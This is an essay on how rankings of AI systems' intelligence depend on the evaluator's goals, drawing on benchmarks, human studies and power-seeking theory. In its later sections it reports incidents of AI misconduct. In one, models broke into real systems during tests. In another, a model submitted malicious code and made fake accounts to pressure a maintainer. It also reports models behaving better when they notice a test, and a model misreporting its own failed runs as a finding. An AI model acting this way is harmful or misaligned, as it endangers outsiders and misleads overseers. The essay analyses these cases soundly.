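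A computer can always simulate this environment, because it only has to store a finite history and one action. Leike and Hutter call such environments "buddy environments", because they prevent other policies from dominating a given policy. Every policy has them, however foolish. Hutter had previously proved that no policy dominates AIXI, but the same is true of a policy that does nothing. Excluding complicated environments wouldn't necessarily help, because a buddy environment needs only a finite number of states.

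Dominance becomes useful again if the evaluator chooses a set of goals that leaves out the buddy environments. Someone who wants to compare ways of opening bicycle locks has no reason to include a lock that jams unless people try the combinations in numerical order. Without that lock, a locksmith who opens every ordinary lock faster than exhaustive search would dominate exhaustive search.

The evaluator's choice of goals still affects the result. Q dominates P if we leave out evaluator 1, but P dominates Q if we consider only evaluator 1. Adding goals to a list can leave the two agents unranked, but it can never reverse which one dominates. If Q dominates P on a short list, Q is better on at least one of those goals, so P can't dominate Q on any longer list that includes them.

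Goals will often disagree about which agent is better. Suppose one agent has a 90 percent chance of beating another on each goal, independently of the rest. Its chance of winning on every goal is 35 percent with ten goals, but only 0.5 percent with fifty. An evaluator who insists on dominance will therefore rarely be able to rank agents tested on a wide range of tasks, even when one of them is better at nearly everything.

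### Reporting a profile

When neither agent dominates, an evaluator can report a profile, which lists the result for each goal separately, as in the earlier table of P's and Q's scores. Readers can then look up the goal they care about or apply their own weights. Hedden and Nebel point out that people are sometimes content with this sort of answer but often want an overall judgment. A company that can afford only one agent has to combine the results.

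A profile also shows how evenly an agent serves different goals, which an average does not show. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed a way to measure this in *operationalizing compatibility with strategy stealing*, a 2020 post. He calculates a system's optimization power for each goal that people can direct it toward, then uses the standard deviation of these scores to measure how unevenly it serves them.

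To score a whole system, Hubinger compares it with a quantilizer, a procedure that picks at random from the best fraction of the possible actions. The system scores log₂(1/q) bits, where q is the smallest fraction for which the quantilizer does at least as well. Using bits makes scores on easy and difficult goals more comparable, since the score depends on how high the system gets in the ranking of actions.

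Hubinger's example is an AI that does whatever Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asks. Pichai presumably wants Google to make money, but also wants his family to be safe and the world to be in good shape. Here are made-up scores, in bits, for two assistants he might use:

| Assistant | Google's profits | Family's safety | State of the world | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
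| First | 20 | 6 | 4 | 10 | 7.1 |
| Second | 9 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 0.8 |

The first assistant has the higher average, but Hubinger would worry about it more. Pichai might give it a lot of power because it is so good at making money, or because Google's competitors use similar systems. His other values could then lose out, even though the assistant always tries to do what he asks. Hubinger thought this was a realistic concern because the training methods of the time worked better for goals that are easy to measure.

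A low standard deviation isn't enough to make a system useful, since a rock has one too, being equally bad at everything. The result also depends on which goals the evaluator includes. Hubinger suggests using the values we might want AI systems to pursue, but people would still have to agree on what those are.

Hubinger's default distribution would make simple policies more likely, so policies that take more bits to describe would score higher. A commenter objected that a system could then look uneven merely because some goals take longer to state. Suppose one algorithm works equally well for every goal, and its program consists of 1,000 bits plus a statement of the goal. If no shorter program does as well, the algorithm scores about 1,050 on a goal that takes 50 bits to state and about 1,500 on one that takes 500. The commenter recommended correcting for the goal's complexity, and Hubinger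 agreed.

### Combining different kinds of measurement

The entries in a profile might not all be in bits. An agent that runs a shop could have its profits measured in dollars, its customers' satisfaction ranked from "annoyed" to "delighted", and the owner's approval measured as a utility. Unlike rankings and utilities, profits are on a ratio scale, so it makes sense to call one amount twice another. Hedden and Nebel consider how to combine such measurements.

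The two obvious ways to make profits and satisfaction comparable both have drawbacks. Turning profits into a ranking discards the size of each lead, so a lead of $1 counts the same as a lead of $10,000. The other way is to assign numbers to satisfaction, which adds information that nobody has measured.

A theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya suggests that the problem is even worse. It concerns rules that work for any set of results, use only those results, and rank one agent above another if it is better in every respect. The rules must also be insensitive to tiny changes in the results, and must produce the same ranking if we change any scale in a way that preserves its meaningful information, such as by switching from dollars to cents. If the measurements fall into groups that can't be compared with each other, one group always determines the ranking, and the others don't even break ties. The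 shop agent's overall score might therefore depend on its profits alone.

Hedden and Nebel think the condition about changing scales goes too far. If the numbers for an object's length, width and height all double, we might have switched from inches to half inches, or the object might be twice as large in each dimension. The usual mathematical framework can't distinguish between these cases, so a rule that ignores changes of unit must also ignore changes in size. They solve this by having the rule work with actual quantities, such as $900, instead of bare numbers. This makes many rules possible, including ones in which every measurement counts.

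For example, say agent A makes a profit of $900 and leaves its customers satisfied, while agent B makes $600 and leaves them delighted. One rule gives a point for every $100 of profit and four extra points for delighted customers, so B wins by 10 points to 9. Recording the profits in cents makes no difference, because 10,000 cents are still worth one point. But if delighted customers are worth only two extra points, A wins by 9 to 8. Hedden and Nebel don't say which rule is right for any particular concept, and they accept that there may be no definite answer.

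## How far real evaluators of AI systems disagree

Most of the reversals above involve invented agents or specially designed reference machines. Real evaluators tend to want similar things, such as correct answers and working code, so their rankings might agree closely enough that it rarely matters whose we use.

### How much benchmarks agree

AI models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, measured this with rank correlations. Two benchmarks have a rank correlation of 1 if they rank models in the same order, and −1 if the orders are opposite. The median for pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two math tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

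These correlations are high, but they still allow many reversals. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, two benchmarks with a rank correlation of 0.73 put 23 percent of model pairs in opposite orders. The figure is 20 percent at a correlation of 0.79 and 25 percent at 0.68, so reversals are only somewhat less common between tests of similar skills.

Epoch AI warns that correlations between benchmarks look higher when the benchmarks cover models released over many years. Almost any test will rank a model from 2019 below one from 2025. Benchmarks may disagree more often about models released within a few months of each other, which are usually the ones people choose between.

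In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and suggested that a single factor, general intelligence, was responsible. Researchers now look for a similar factor in AI benchmarks. A common method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. If every pair of k benchmarks has the same correlation r, this sum accounts for the following share of the variation:

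(1 + (k − 1) × r) / k.

With ten benchmarks and a correlation of 0.73, the share is 76 percent.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used a related method on 156 models and ten benchmarks, and found that one factor accounted for 75 percent of the variation. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70 percent, with up to two smaller factors that exceed what chance would produce. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found 90 percent for 19 models on five benchmarks. In tests of people, one factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent.

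Other studies have found less agreement. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the main factor accounts for about half the variation. *CogBattery* (2026) gave 54 models a set of cognitive tasks, and the main factor accounts for only 39 percent. Part of the difference comes from the number of tests. If every pair of benchmarks has a correlation of 0.5, the main factor accounts for 60 percent of the variation across five benchmarks but 51 percent across forty.

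A large main factor doesn't by itself mean that evaluators agree. If somebody reversed the scoring of one benchmark so that wrong answers earned points, the main factor would account for exactly the same share of the variation, because the method would give that benchmark a negative weight. The fact that all the weights in Epoch AI's main factor are positive is better evidence of agreement. But the benchmarks' designers had all chosen to reward success at their tasks, so it is little evidence of how someone with a very different goal would rank the models.

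### The second factor

Epoch AI also found a second factor, though it was barely larger than chance would produce. Models score high on it if they are good at operating computers and doing office tasks for their overall level, and low if they are unusually good at understanding video or at very hard math. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI called it "Claudiness".

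Two models with the same general capability can therefore suit different evaluators. An evaluator who needs an agent to fill in forms might choose the more Claude-like model, while someone who needs help with a proof might choose the other.

The post describes two possible explanations for the main factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability makes a model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but customers want all of them, so developers work on all of them at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. The author took the second factor as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models were not exceptional at advanced math.

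Benchmarks may agree partly because developers have been trying to please the same evaluators. If so, the agreement could weaken if developers began to specialize. To look for such a change, Krakauer analyzed four benchmarks in separate periods. The main factor explained 92 percent of the variance in scores for eight models released from March 2023 to March 2024, and 64 percent for four models released from September 2024 onward, when developers began training models to reason at length. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to establish a trend.

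Studies also differ in how many factors they find. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts one analysis that found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modeling) with another that found only one.

In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared six possible structures using more than 4,000 entries on a public leaderboard for open models. The structure that best predicted held-out answers had one general factor plus a separate factor for each of the six benchmarks. Larger models tended to do better overall, but progress on one benchmark sometimes went with worse results on another. The submitter's identity accounted for about 9 percent of the variation relevant to rankings, more than the model's architecture did. This could reflect differences in how the models were trained, or merely in how people prepared and documented their entries.

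Evaluators who speak different languages would mostly agree too. In the language understanding tests in *DEPART* (2026), differences between models accounted for 66.7 percent of the variation in scores. Only 7 to 9 percent came from particular models being unusually good or bad in particular languages. Evaluators working in different languages can rank models differently only because of this smaller share, since the order stays the same if every model's score drops by the same amount in, for example, Swahili.

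### Two models that tie on an index

Epoch AI combines results from 41 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It works out how difficult each benchmark is from the results of models that have taken several of them, and gives models more credit for doing well on harder ones. This lets Epoch AI compare two models that have not taken all the same benchmarks.

The order of two models can change if the index covers only one subject. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software engineering alone, Astra scored 164 and Fable scored 167.

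Epoch AI's staff later compared AI models with human employees (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The researchers gave six models 11 tasks drawn from work at Epoch, including designing graphics, planning research and investigating data centers. Each model got about as much background as a new employee would get, along with a workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

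*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reports how AI models scored when graders used lists of the requirements they would expect an employee to meet. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 each met 65 percent of these requirements on average, but a task counted as a success only if the work was good enough to use without corrections.

The models' mistakes were often failures of judgment. In one experiment, Astra set the answer length limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22 percent of runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about those models. Fable produced a cluttered graphic where a human designer had made a simple one.

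Hong (2026) tested the two newer models that topped the Epoch Capabilities Index in a second round, published in November as *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* The two were roughly tied on the index, but GPT-6.2 Astra met 65 percent of the requirements and Claude Fable 5.2 met 82 percent. None of the six models reached the standard for an employee on any task.

The same graders' judgments therefore support two different conclusions. The two models tie at zero on finished tasks, but Fable leads by 17 points on requirements met. An employer who wants to hand over a job completely might care only about finished tasks, while one who plans to have a person correct the work might care more about requirements met.

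The choice of tasks also affected the results. Epoch AI had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. If Fable 5.1 had met every requirement on that task, including the task would have raised the model's October average from 65 to about 68 percent and given it at least one success.

Other evaluators compared Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra in the same month. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, reported that Astra was three points behind Fable on an index from the company Artificial Analysis. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked Astra first on GDPx, their benchmark of 206 tasks from 11 fields, but thought it was bad at software engineering.

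| Evaluator | What counts | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's index | 41 benchmarks, with more credit for harder ones | Roughly tied |
| Artificial Analysis's index | A different set of benchmarks | Fable 5.2 ahead by 3 points |
| Epoch AI's staff | Requirements for work at Epoch | Fable 5.2 ahead by 17 points |
| GDPx | Tasks in fields such as chip design, law and trading | GPT-6.2 Astra first |

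Kan and colleagues think AI will have most of its impact in a few fields, so they covered cybersecurity and chip design but left out government and real estate. They criticize benchmarks that choose fields by their share of the economy, but a local council deciding which model to buy would have reason to prefer that approach.

The points on these scales aren't comparable either. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares Epoch's index to IQ, where the gap between 85 and 100 may not equal the gap between 115 and 130. A three-point lead on one index could be larger or smaller than a 17-point lead in Epoch's staff grading.

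### Is the work good enough?

A much harder standard can leave the same model in first place. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, uses 240 freelance projects from 23 fields that professionals had completed for pay. Evaluators judge whether a client would accept an AI agent's work as at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects and GPT-5 on 1.7 percent, a difference of only about two projects.

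OpenAI's GDPval, from September 2025, also compares AI with professionals. Experienced workers from 44 occupations compared a model's work with a person's without knowing which was which. They judged GPT-5's work to be at least as good as the professional's about 40 percent of the time.

GDPval mostly asks for documents, spreadsheets and slides, and supplies the instructions and files. The Remote Labor Index includes long projects in areas such as animation and architecture. Because the tasks differ as well as the standard, we can't tell from the gap between 1.7 and 40 percent how much more demanding freelance clients are.

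GDPval's graders also valued different qualities in different models. Claude Opus 4.1 did best overall and stood out for the appearance of its work, such as slide layout, while GPT-5 stood out for accuracy. A manager who needs a presentation for clients and an accountant who needs correct totals might reasonably disagree about which model is better.

More recent results from the Remote Labor Index rank three models in the same order as Epoch's index. According to figures Anthropic published in November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3 percent of projects, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on about 21 percent each. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch's index. The other two had tied at 169 in October. Fable 5.2's five-point lead on that index corresponds to nearly twice as many successful projects.

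Yet many people wouldn't notice this improvement. Mowshowitz, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), wrote that Fable 5.2 isn't noticeably better than Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes. Someone who asks for recipes and short emails might be equally happy with both, and so prefer whichever is cheaper or has a more pleasant style. This person can still agree that Fable can do harder things. They are judging how useful it is to them, while the Remote Labor Index measures its ability to do difficult work.

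Some apparent disagreements come from different definitions. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, called Fable 5.2 "almost" an artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as a system as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. Hong found a week later that it couldn't meet Epoch's standard for a single task. But Mollick excluded most actual jobs from his definition, and he too found areas where the model fell well behind people. He and Hong could agree about everything Fable can do and still disagree about whether it has reached human level.

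### Disagreement or noise?

Before concluding that two evaluators want different things, we need to know how often one evaluator would disagree with itself. In Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, AI agents do long tasks in investment banking, law and consulting. Mercor, a company that sells expert data to AI developers, gives each score a margin of error:

| Model | Score | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
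| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 75.5% | ±4.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 73.5% | ±4.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.6% | ±4.9 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 67.8% | ±5.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.8% | ±5.1 |

If these are independent 95 percent margins, two equally good models would score at least 2 points apart more than half the time. So another benchmark could rank Opus 5.5 above Sonnet 5.5 without measuring anything different. Sonnet's lead of nearly 7 points over Fable 5.1 is harder to attribute to luck, but still borderline.

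The same check applies to Epoch's 17-point gap. Suppose two equally good models' scores typically differ by 25 points on a single task, in either direction. Over 11 tasks, luck would typically produce a gap of about 7.5 points between their averages. A 17-point gap would then be unlikely, but an 8-point gap would be common. If the typical difference on a single task were 50 points, even a 17-point gap could easily be luck. Repeating each task several times would show how much of this variation comes from the models' inconsistency.

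Human graders also disagree with each other. In GDPval, two experts comparing the same pieces of work agreed 71 percent of the time, and an automated grader agreed with the experts 66 percent of the time. The 71 percent figure doesn't show whether the experts disagreed because they graded carelessly or because they had different preferences. An evaluator could test this by giving them the same work again after a few weeks. If they often changed their answers, much of the disagreement would be noise, but if they gave the same answers, it would more likely reflect their preferences.

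Averaging many graders' answers reduces noise, but it can hide disagreement between them. If half the graders always prefer short reports and half always prefer detailed ones, collecting more answers will bring the average closer to a tie, even though no grader considers the two equally good.

### Asking different people

When people judge models by talking to them, the ranking can depend on who takes part. In its HUMAINE study, Prolific, a company that recruits research participants, asked 23,404 people in the US and UK to compare 28 models. Participants talked to two models at a time and chose the better one, both overall and on particular qualities. Prolific sorted the participants into 22 groups by age, ethnicity and political affiliation.

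Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with an estimated 95.6 percent chance of being the best overall. But some models ranked quite differently in different age groups, and age divided people more than ethnicity or politics did. A ranking from a website with mostly young users could therefore mislead a company whose customers are mostly retired.

Suppose 60 percent of people under 35 prefer model X to model Y, while only 45 percent of older people do. The overall result depends on how many young people take part:

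| Share of participants under 35 | Prefer X | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 48.75% | Y |
| 33.3% | 50% | Tie |
| 70% | 55.5% | X |

Nobody in this example changes their mind. Weighting the answers to match the national population would make the result represent the country better, but someone choosing a model for a school would want different weights.

How often people see a difference between two models also depends on the quality they are judging. HUMAINE's participants called a tie 10 percent of the time when choosing an overall winner, but 65 percent of the time when judging trust, ethics and safety. Most of these conversations probably gave them little reason to distrust either model. A ranking by trustworthiness would therefore depend on a minority of the comparisons and be much less certain than an overall ranking.

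An earlier dataset, PRISM (2024), covered more of the world. Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, who had about 8,000 conversations with 21 language models and rated the replies. Some models moved several places in the ranking depending on which region's participants rated them. The models are now out of date, but the comparison between regions is still useful evidence about people.

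It is hard to tell how much of this movement comes from different values, because participants chose many of their own topics. People in two regions may have rated a model differently because they asked it about different things. Asking everyone to rate the same replies could test this.

Rankings from small groups are also unstable. If 55 percent of people in a region prefer model X to model Y, a sample of 100 people will show a majority for Y about 13 percent of the time. A ranking of 21 models involves 210 such comparisons, so a few will probably come out the wrong way. To measure this instability, researchers can split each group in half at random and rank the models separately for each half. If the rankings from the two halves differ as much as those from young and old people, there is no evidence of an age difference.

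### Counting harm to other people

All these evaluators were judging the work they had asked for. Someone outside the test might care about very different consequences.

Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to hide what they did.

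A score for task completion could count a successful break-in as progress, while the owners of the affected systems would rank it near the bottom. The testers presumably didn't want to harm anyone either, but they had defined success for a simulation that contained no outsiders to harm. Their scoring rule no longer matched their preferences once the simulation turned out to be connected to the real world.

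Anthropic's account doesn't provide a ranking of many models by both success and harm, but made-up numbers can illustrate how the two might differ. Suppose agent A completes 90 of 100 tasks and harms an outsider in five of them. Agent B completes 80 and harms an outsider in one. The evaluator subtracts a penalty for each case of harm:

| Penalty for each case of harm | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
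| 0 tasks | 90 | 80 |
| 2.5 tasks | 77.5 | 77.5 |
| 10 tasks | 40 | 70 |

A leads if the evaluator considers one case of harm less serious than 2.5 failed tasks. Otherwise, B ties or leads. More testing could better estimate how often each agent succeeds and causes harm, but it can't determine the penalty for harm.

The evaluator also has to decide what counts as harm. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported that no harm resulted. An evaluator who counts only actual damage would not penalize the model, while one who counts attempts would.

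The institute then replayed the scenario. Telling the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test didn't make it attack less often. But when the researchers asked it separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful, which suggests that a failure to recognize harm doesn't fully explain its behavior. The model could therefore score very differently on a test of moral knowledge than on an evaluation of what it does.

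Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that someone was testing them. They might behave better in general, or only when they notice a test. The attack rate alone doesn't show which, so it may overstate how well they would behave in real use.

Developers now compare models by conduct as well as ability. OpenAI gave several leading models computer tasks chosen to elicit misbehavior, and reported that GPT-6 Astra caused the fewest misaligned outcomes. All the models used the same general-purpose setup, without the extra protections OpenAI normally adds to its products. This makes the comparison fairer, but the comparison doesn't measure how safe the finished products are. OpenAI was also evaluating its own model, using tasks and a definition of misbehavior it had chosen.

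The same model can be better in both ability and conduct. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, OpenAI reported that Astra scored 72.6 percent and took about 40 minutes per task, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 percent and took about 75 minutes. If Sol also caused more misaligned outcomes, Astra would be better in success, speed and conduct, so evaluators could disagree about how much each matters and still all prefer Astra.

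Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, sets a strict order of priorities for its own models, with human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail a task if it can only complete it by working around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

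If an evaluator used this to score agents A and B, and each harm to an outsider broke a rule, B would beat A no matter how many more tasks A completed. But an agent that did nothing would beat both, because it would never break a rule. The evaluator could avoid this by requiring a minimum number of completed tasks before comparing conduct. The result would then depend on the minimum chosen. B would win if it were 75 tasks, but only A would qualify if it were 85.

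## Does dependence on the evaluator make intelligence ill-defined?

If changing the ordering of outcomes can reverse a verdict about two agents, perhaps there was never a fact for the verdict to get right. The argument runs as follows:

1. An intelligence score needs an ordering of outcomes.
2. For some pairs of agents, different orderings reverse the verdict.
3. No ordering is privileged.
4. So there is no fact about which of those agents is more intelligent.

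The conclusion applies only to pairs of agents whose ranking reverses from one ordering to another. If one agent does better than another by every ordering under consideration, it ranks higher even if none of those orderings is privileged.

### Can a score do without an ordering?

Some definitions of intelligence don't mention goals. One equates intelligence with compression, which can be measured without knowing the program's goals. A program that predicts data well can store it in fewer bits by giving short codes to the data it predicts is likely. The Hutter Prize rewards people for compressing a file of Wikipedia text as much as possible. According to *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025), the prize is based on the idea that the ability to compress information is equivalent to intelligence.

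Some evidence supports the connection. *Agentic System as Compressor* (2026) cites measurements in which language models that compress better also perform better on other tasks, in a nearly linear relationship. But somebody chose the right and wrong answers for those tasks, so the evidence shows that compression predicts success by familiar standards.

Compression also has its own ordering, which ranks shorter files above longer ones. Few people would object to it, but somebody still has to choose which file to compress. Suppose compressor A shrinks text to 15 percent of its original size and photographs to 60 percent, while compressor B shrinks them to 20 and 45 percent. If a 100-megabyte file is four-fifths text and the rest photographs, A reduces it to 24 megabytes and B to 25. If it is half text, A reduces it to 37.5 megabytes and B to 32.5. A would win a prize for compressing Wikipedia's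 text.

A compression score also counts every bit equally, regardless of what it describes. For example, two programs might forecast a river's level for 100 days, one of which brings a flood. The first program is slightly better on ordinary days, which saves it 10 bits in total. On the day before the flood, the second program gives the flood a probability of 1/2 and the first gives it 1/64, which saves the second program 5 bits. The first program compresses the record better, but people who live by the river would rather have the second. Chen concluded that definitions based on prediction can't adequately explain how predictions relate to behavior and benefits, so he added to his definition the ability to benefit from predictions.

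Other definitions, such as Chollet's measure of skill acquisition in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, focus on learning. Each task in his formal framework includes a scoring function that rates how appropriate a response is, so every task comes with an ordering of responses. He assumes that the system aims for high scores, without trying to model why it would. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that Chollet's benchmarks risk measuring aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence.

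A definition of intelligence can depend on a ranking of outcomes because of a single word. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) defines intelligence as the capacity to acquire, compress and use "useful" internal structure. A large random table doesn't qualify, however much it stores, because it doesn't help a system choose better actions or keep its future viable. Calling an action "better" requires a standard, which *A Matter of Time* (2026) makes explicit. Its measure gives credit for new skills only while the system meets a declared criterion of viability, which roughly means that it keeps itself going. If the criterion were staying out of danger, a space probe deliberately sent on a one-way trip into Jupiter's atmosphere would get no credit for learning to steer better on the way down.

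We can apply these definitions without knowing the agent's goals, which is an advantage, but an evaluator must still supply the data, the tasks or the criterion of usefulness.

### How often do orderings reverse the verdict?

If every possible ordering of outcomes counts, the ranking of agents P and Q is certain to depend on the ordering, since half of all orderings put P's outcome above Q's and half put it below. But most of these orderings don't match anyone's preferences. Scores on different benchmarks share a common factor, which suggests that the people who test AI systems want fairly similar things, though many pairs of models still rank in opposite orders on different benchmarks.

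People with different goals may also agree because their goals require the same means. Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom argued that survival, resources and information are useful for a very wide range of goals, an idea known as instrumental convergence. An evaluator could therefore compare agents by the means they have gained, without specifying what the means are for.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines an agent's power as how well it could do on average across many goals. Suppose the value of each outcome is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent with only one outcome available can expect a value of 1/2. An agent that can choose the better of two outcomes can expect 2/3, and one that can choose the best of nine can expect 9/10.

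Treating all goals equally doesn't always produce a tie. P and Q tie because each always ends up with one particular outcome. Now suppose there are ten possible outcomes, and one agent can still choose any of nine while another has committed itself to the tenth. The first agent can reach the best outcome under 90 percent of orderings, and the second under only 10 percent.

Turner and colleagues proved that in many environments where an agent can be shut down, most reward functions favor keeping options open. But they point out that an agent's power depends on which goals the evaluator includes and how much weight each one gets. If the evaluator puts all the weight on the goal of being shut down, an agent that has been shut down has as much power as possible.

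In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) looked for comparisons that hold whatever the agent's goal is. One position is at least as good as another for every goal if it offers all the same possibilities and more. Survival comes close to meeting this condition, since a surviving agent can usually get the same results as a destroyed one by doing nothing. Free information is another example, because an agent can always ignore it. But most real choices open some possibilities and close others.

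Tarsney proved that no complete ranking of positions by power can reliably predict which positions agents with unknown goals are more likely to choose. His proof compares two positions, shown here with ten possible outcomes. In position 1, an agent can rule out one outcome and leave the other nine equally likely. In position 2, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/4, which leaves each of the others at 1/12. The table shows the highest expected utility two kinds of agent can get.

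| Agent | Position 1 | Position 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (nine outcomes worth 1, one worth 0) | 1 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please (one outcome worth 1, nine worth 0) | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The easy-to-please agent mainly wants to avoid one disaster, while the other agent wants the best chance of the only outcome it likes. Their disagreement would disappear if a third position let either agent bring about any outcome with certainty, because both would rank that position first. Tarsney therefore expects shared means to matter most for agents that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

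Even when an agent clearly gains power, it matters who holds it. Money in a thief's account helps the thief, not the victim. Tarsney thinks when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, one agent's power comes at least partly at the expense of another's. Two people might therefore agree that an AI system has become very good at acquiring resources, but one might rank the result first and the other last.

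Counting resources can also mislead an evaluator about ability. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that agents don't necessarily pursue everything that would help them. Money would further many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. An evaluator who counted money would rank a successful bank robber above an equally capable person with scruples. Counting resources can also overrate an agent. Thorstad describes one that learned to open chests with keys but, in places with plenty of keys, collected them and ignored the chests, so a count of its keys would make it look very successful.

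### Is any ordering privileged?

The agent's own ordering is the best one to use when we want to predict what the agent will do. But its behavior may not reveal that ordering, and an evaluator can attribute trivial goals to anything. Even if we knew that P and Q each wanted exactly the outcome it produced, both would score 3 bits, which wouldn't help someone choosing between them for a job.

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue in *Unsocial Intelligence* that judging agents by their own goals isn't neutral either. They call the assumption behind this approach the instrumentality thesis. The thesis corresponds to what Müller and Cannon call instrumental intelligence, which doesn't include judging whether a goal is worth pursuing. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that whether to include this judgment depends partly on whether we want machines that can question the goals their designers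 gave them.

The people an agent affects have a strong claim to have their rankings count in deciding whether to use it, since they will live with the results. But their rankings can conflict, and combining them requires choosing how much weight each gets.

Which goals count as simple depends on the reference machine, so simplicity is a less neutral standard than it might seem. A goal's simplicity also gives nobody a reason to care about it, as with the very simple goal of printing as many zeros as possible.

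Chollet argues that a measure of intelligence needs a definite scope, and that the tasks relevant to humans are the only scope we can meaningfully approach at present. To make tests fair to machines, he would assume only knowledge that people seem to be born with, such as that objects persist and that some things act on purpose. He would exclude language, and even arrows, because people have to learn what they mean. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues reply that he assumes a single space of human tasks, although critics of human intelligence tests have long argued that people's abilities and experiences are too diverse for this. Chollet accepts that many definitions of intelligence may be valid in different contexts.

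None of these orderings is right for every purpose, but the question being asked often determines which one to use. For example, someone who asks whether a program could beat the world chess champion has already chosen to rank winning above losing.

### The comparison with velocity

Velocity is well-defined even though it depends on the frame of reference. On a train moving at 100 kilometers an hour, one passenger sits still while another walks toward the back at 5 kilometers an hour. The walker is faster relative to the train, at 5 to 0, but the seated passenger is faster relative to the track, at 100 to 95. Each measurement is correct relative to its frame, and neither frame is privileged in physics.

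The argument about intelligence makes the same mistake. Its premises show at most that there is no fact about which of two agents is more intelligent until somebody specifies an ordering of outcomes, which doesn't rule out there being a fact once the ordering is specified.

Alexander thinks any definition that can't avoid depending on arbitrary choices should leave them open as parameters. He compares an agent with a copy of it that stops playing once it has earned a total reward of 1. If the original is equally likely to gain 3 or lose 2 from then on, it finishes with either 4 or −1, an average of 1.5, while the copy always finishes with at least 1. An evaluator who wants the highest average will prefer the original, and one who must avoid a loss will prefer the copy. Alexander therefore concludes that when environments can punish agents, relative intelligence should depend on how much risk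 we are willing to take.

He suggests that the ultrafilter in his voting method could serve as a single parameter covering this choice and many others. But other people can check a verdict that depends on a parameter only if the evaluator can tell them the parameter's value, which is impossible for a free ultrafilter.

Anyone who knows the train's speed can convert velocities from one frame to the other by adding or subtracting 100, but no such rule converts intelligence scores from one ordering to another. Suppose there are eight equally likely outcomes. One agent gets the best outcome half the time and the worst half the time, and another is equally likely to get the second-best or the fourth-best. Both average 1.5 bits. If we reverse the ordering, the first agent still averages 1.5 bits but the second averages only 0.44, so knowing both orderings isn't enough to convert a score of 1.5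 from one to the other.

If an evaluator publishes how often each agent produced each outcome, readers can convert that record into scores using their own orderings of the outcomes. This works only if the outcome descriptions include what those readers care about. For example, a list of bicycle prices won't help someone who wants to know whether the seller's agent lied.

An intelligence score can be well-defined under one evaluator's ordering of outcomes even if no rule converts it into a score under another's. Similarly, whether a key fits depends on the lock, but it is a definite fact that a key opens a particular lock, even if this may tell us nothing about the next one. But people usually want an intelligence score to help them predict how an agent will do on untested tasks. Correlations between benchmarks, and the fact that different goals can share the same means, partly take the place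 of a conversion rule. Without them, "more intelligent" would be well-defined relative to each ordering but of little use beyond it.

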